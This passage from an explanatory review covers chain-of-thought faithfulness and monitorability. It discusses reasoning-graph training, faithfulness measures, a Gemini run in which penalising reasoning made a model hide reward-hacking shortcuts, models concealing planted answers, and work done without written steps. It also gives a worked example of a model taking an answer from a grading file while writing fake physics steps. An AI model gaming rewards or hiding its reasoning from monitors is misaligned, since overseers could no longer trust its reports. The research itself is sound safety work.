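- Each constant or calculated value that also appears in a reference graph earns 1 point.

If the table is the reference graph, an exact copy scores 2 + 3 + 7 = 12. A graph with g = 9.5 gives 19.5 m/s and matches only three of the constants, so it scores 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. A model that had memorised the answer precisely enough could enter it as a constant and multiply it by 1, which would also score 6. The reward therefore discourages such empty graphs, but running a graph doesn't show whether it is empty.

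The table below shows average accuracy across the four models. In the two proof tasks, the whole proof had to be right.

| Task | Ordinary chain, examples only | Ordinary chain, GRPO only | Graph, examples only | Graph, examples then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems with altered arithmetic (GSM8K+) | 24% | 8% | 33% | 35% |
| Computer-generated word problems (iGSM) | 49% | 32% | 47% | 59% |
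| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 40% | 61% | 14% | 19% |
| Science proofs (Entailment) | 4% | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Logic proofs (ProofWriter) | 48% | 10% | 48% | 61% |

Models trained to write graphs, first on worked examples and then with GRPO, did best on four of the five tasks. But the models trained with GRPO to write ordinary chains had not been trained on worked examples first. Their reward also covered only the answer and its format, which put them at a disadvantage when the score depended on the proof. Among models trained only on examples, those that wrote graphs did better than those that wrote ordinary chains on two tasks, equally well on one and worse on two.

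Senatorov and colleagues suggest that ordinary chains did better on MATH partly because the models had memorised solutions to many of its problems. Another possible reason is that a graph leaves no space for working out which calculation to do, so a model can't try an approach, find a problem and start again. This would fit the mistakes in the graphs, most of which were wrong operations or formulas.

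The graphs were also short. On iGSM, Qwen3-4B's graphs averaged 233 tokens, while its ordinary chains after GRPO averaged 1,423. But three of the four models wrote even shorter ordinary chains after training on examples alone.

### Whether a model follows its own graph

In a separate experiment, Senatorov and colleagues had the models write an answer after the graph and rewarded them during training when the two agreed. After GRPO, the accuracy of the written answers differed from that of the answers the program calculated by an average of only 0.2 percentage points on iGSM and 0.4 on MATH.

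Qwen3-4B's two accuracies on MATH differed by less than half a point, but its written answer agreed with its graph only 69% of the time.

A stricter test also changed the graph and asked for a new answer. If g became 9.5, for example, the model should write 19.5 m/s. A response counted as faithful only if the model's answers matched both the original and changed graphs. GRPO raised the average rate of faithful responses from 21% to 40% on MATH, from 44% to 48% on iGSM and from 49% to 52% on ProofWriter. Some failures may be arithmetic errors, because the models had to calculate the value without writing out any more steps.

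Every model trained on graphs scored zero on GSM8K+, a set of problems that gives +, −, × and ÷ new meanings, which the prompt explains. For instance, + might mean "add the numbers and subtract 2", so that 3 + 4 = 5. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right answer under the new rules 44.3% of the time, but its written answers were right only 0.2% of the time, and 42.0% of them matched the answers to the original problems.

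Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model was giving memorised answers. But it may have worked from its own graph and defaulted to ordinary arithmetic, writing 7 for 3 + 4, which would also explain why the 42.0% is so close to the share of correct graphs. Changing the numbers in the problems would help separate the two explanations, since a model that only repeated memorised answers would get the new problems wrong.

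### What running the graph leaves open

When a program calculates the answer from the graph, the graph is certain to determine the answer, even if the model would have written a different one. But the program can't show where the model got the numbers or why it chose the operations.

The height of 20 m comes from the prompt and g = 9.8 from memory, but this format labels both only as constants. In the ordinary chain, the formula v² = 2gh was a recalled step with its own node. In this format, it appears only in the choice of operations and in the constants 2 and 0.5. The instructions for making the example graphs call for constants to be numbers from the problem, but the format doesn't enforce this. The researchers' error analysis counts wrong constants together with wrong operations, so it doesn't show how often a model misread or misremembered a number.

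A hint can influence the graph without appearing in it. If a professor's suggestion of 14 m/s led the model to leave out the factor of 2, the program would correctly calculate √196 = 14. Every arrow would be accurate, but the graph would have no node for the professor's suggestion.

### Training a model to rely on its written premises

Liu and colleagues tried to make ordinary chains more faithful by changing how they fine-tune a model on its own solutions. In standard rejection sampling fine-tuning, the model solves each training problem and then learns from the solutions with right answers. The faithfulness-aware version instead maximises

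(1 − α) × ln P(chain | all earlier text) + α × ln P(chain | parents only),

where α is between 0 and 1. The second term is higher if the model can predict each step from the prompt and the step's parents alone. For the last line of the falling-object chain, this encourages the model to get 19.8 m/s from v² = 392 without using the other steps. A joint version also deletes steps with no path to the answer before training.

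The table gives the average unfaithfulness score and accuracy of Qwen3-4B. A higher unfaithfulness score means that more of the model's measured dependence is on steps that a reader wouldn't count as premises.

| Training | MATH, unfaithfulness | MATH, accuracy | Omni-MATH-2, unfaithfulness | Omni-MATH-2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | 75.7% | 0.221 | 34.3% |
| Standard | 0.198 | 78.2% | 0.221 | 35.9% |
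| Faithfulness-aware | 0.197 | 78.5% | 0.218 | 35.9% |
| Joint | 0.183 | 78.8% | 0.209 | 35.9% |

Standard fine-tuning, which selects solutions for their right answers, made the model more accurate but also raised its unfaithfulness score. The increase on MATH is the clearest change. The faithfulness-aware version barely reduced the score compared with standard fine-tuning, and the difference of 0.001 on MATH is much smaller than the standard errors of about 0.006. The joint version lowered the score more, but on MATH the score was still higher than before any fine-tuning. On Omni-MATH-2, it lowered the score to 0.012 below the starting level, which could be due to chance because the standard errors there are about 0.007.

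Most of the joint version's improvement seems to come from deleting steps. The way the score works may partly explain this, because a chain with fewer unrelated steps gives the model less text other than the written premises to depend on.

Deleting steps makes a reasoning graph easier to read because it has fewer dead ends. But it could also teach a model to stop writing down approaches that it still considers internally, and the graph would then be missing nodes for that work. The unfaithfulness score couldn't detect this because it measures only the influence of written steps.

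### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Training can also remove steps that a monitor needs. In reinforcement learning, models sometimes earn the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

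According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the chains of thought during the run. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took but didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall is in the use of certain words, not in the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26% more, or 1,260, at the end, it would have mentioned 888 at the start and about 801 at the end, a fall of only 10%. A monitor that counted the telltale words would have suggested that shortcuts were becoming much rarer when they were probably becoming more common.

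In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, how often the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same throughout. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of training any production model.

Suppose the model finds the answer to the falling-object problem in a file meant for the grading software. When the chain includes "The file gives 19.8 m/s, so I'll use that", the graph has a node for the file and an arrow from it to the answer. If training discourages the model from writing that sentence, the node disappears. If the model writes the four physics steps instead, the graph also has a false arrow from v² = 392 to the answer. A reader could question that arrow because both steps are visible, but couldn't tell from the text that the model had used the file.

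Developers may produce a similar effect without penalising what the chain contains. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports reinforcement learning experiments with open models. Some runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from its original predictions. Models trained with this penalty learned to take shortcuts while writing chains that described solving the problem properly. One possible reason is that the original model rarely wrote about shortcuts, so the penalty discouraged the trained models from doing so.

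Google cites its own run as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning, and OpenAI has committed to a similar policy for its leading models. Training on chains of thought may not always do harm, though. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's safety team, mentions a framework for working out when developers can do it safely.

### How well models control their chains

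A model might also leave something out of its chain of thought because a user asks it to, or because it expects a monitor to read the chain. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) measured how well 13 models could follow instructions about the chain. It used over 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words.

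The share of chains that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their chains that they were failing to follow it, then continued to fail. Telling them about a monitor raised that share slightly.

Larger open models had more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. Reinforcement learning cut one 7-billion-parameter model's control score by more than a factor of ten. Developers usually increase both model size and reinforcement learning, so these results don't show whether future models will have more or less control.

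Only some of the instructions affect reasoning graphs. Writing a chain in lowercase leaves its nodes unchanged, but avoiding a topic may remove some. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper that reports OpenAI's results, gives the example of working on a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this kind only 5% of the time. Even when a model succeeds, it may express the same idea in other words, which leaves the node in the graph.

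The models followed instructions better in their final responses than in their chains of thought. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues could get models to conceal a planted answer, since they scored solutions written for the user. A model can shape a graph drawn from such a solution more easily than one drawn from its chain.

Low scores are somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI acknowledges that following a user's instructions is only a proxy for a model hiding something on its own initiative. A chain of thought can also omit an influence without the model deliberately controlling it, as in the experiments with planted hints.

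Not every model scores low, either. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist then. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that leading models were getting better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows.

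In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, an online summary of the research, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues hypothesize that training pressure could explain why earlier Claude models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more control over their chains of thought than recent ones. They also suggest that the difference may arise because the recent models had more reinforcement learning.

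### Work that a model doesn't write down

A node can also be missing because the model didn't need to write the step. AISI found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The ability may therefore grow even if developers apply no training pressure to the chain of thought.

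If a stronger model answers the falling-object question with only "19.8 m/s", the graph of its response lacks the intermediate steps, just as the graph for "Austin" lacked Texas. The response doesn't misrepresent anything, but it gives a reader no steps to check. For the same reason, comparing graphs from an older and a newer model could be misleading. A smaller graph may mean that the newer model took fewer detours or that it did more steps without writing them out.

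Korbak and colleagues' argument about layers implies that an ordinary transformer should still have to write something down to solve a hard enough problem. Google DeepMind's safety team points out that this argument shows only that the chain must contain the necessary information, which people may not be able to understand. Both groups expect models to reason in readable language by default, and the DeepMind team has built an automatic rating of how readable chains are.

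The argument also depends on the design of the network. Looped language models, for example, run the same layers several times before producing a token. A result from a late layer can then return to an earlier one without passing through the text, so the model can do a longer series of calculations between written steps. If it worked out v² = 392 in one pass and took the square root in another, the chain of thought might contain only the answer.

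Text diffusion models also change the order of writing. They refine a whole block of text over several passes instead of adding one token at a time. Google DeepMind's team has examined one such model, DiffusionGemma, to find out how much of the argument still applies. Such a model could draft the answer early and then revise the steps above it to fit. An arrow in the reasoning graph could then run from a later line to an earlier one, which the usual rule for drawing these graphs doesn't allow.
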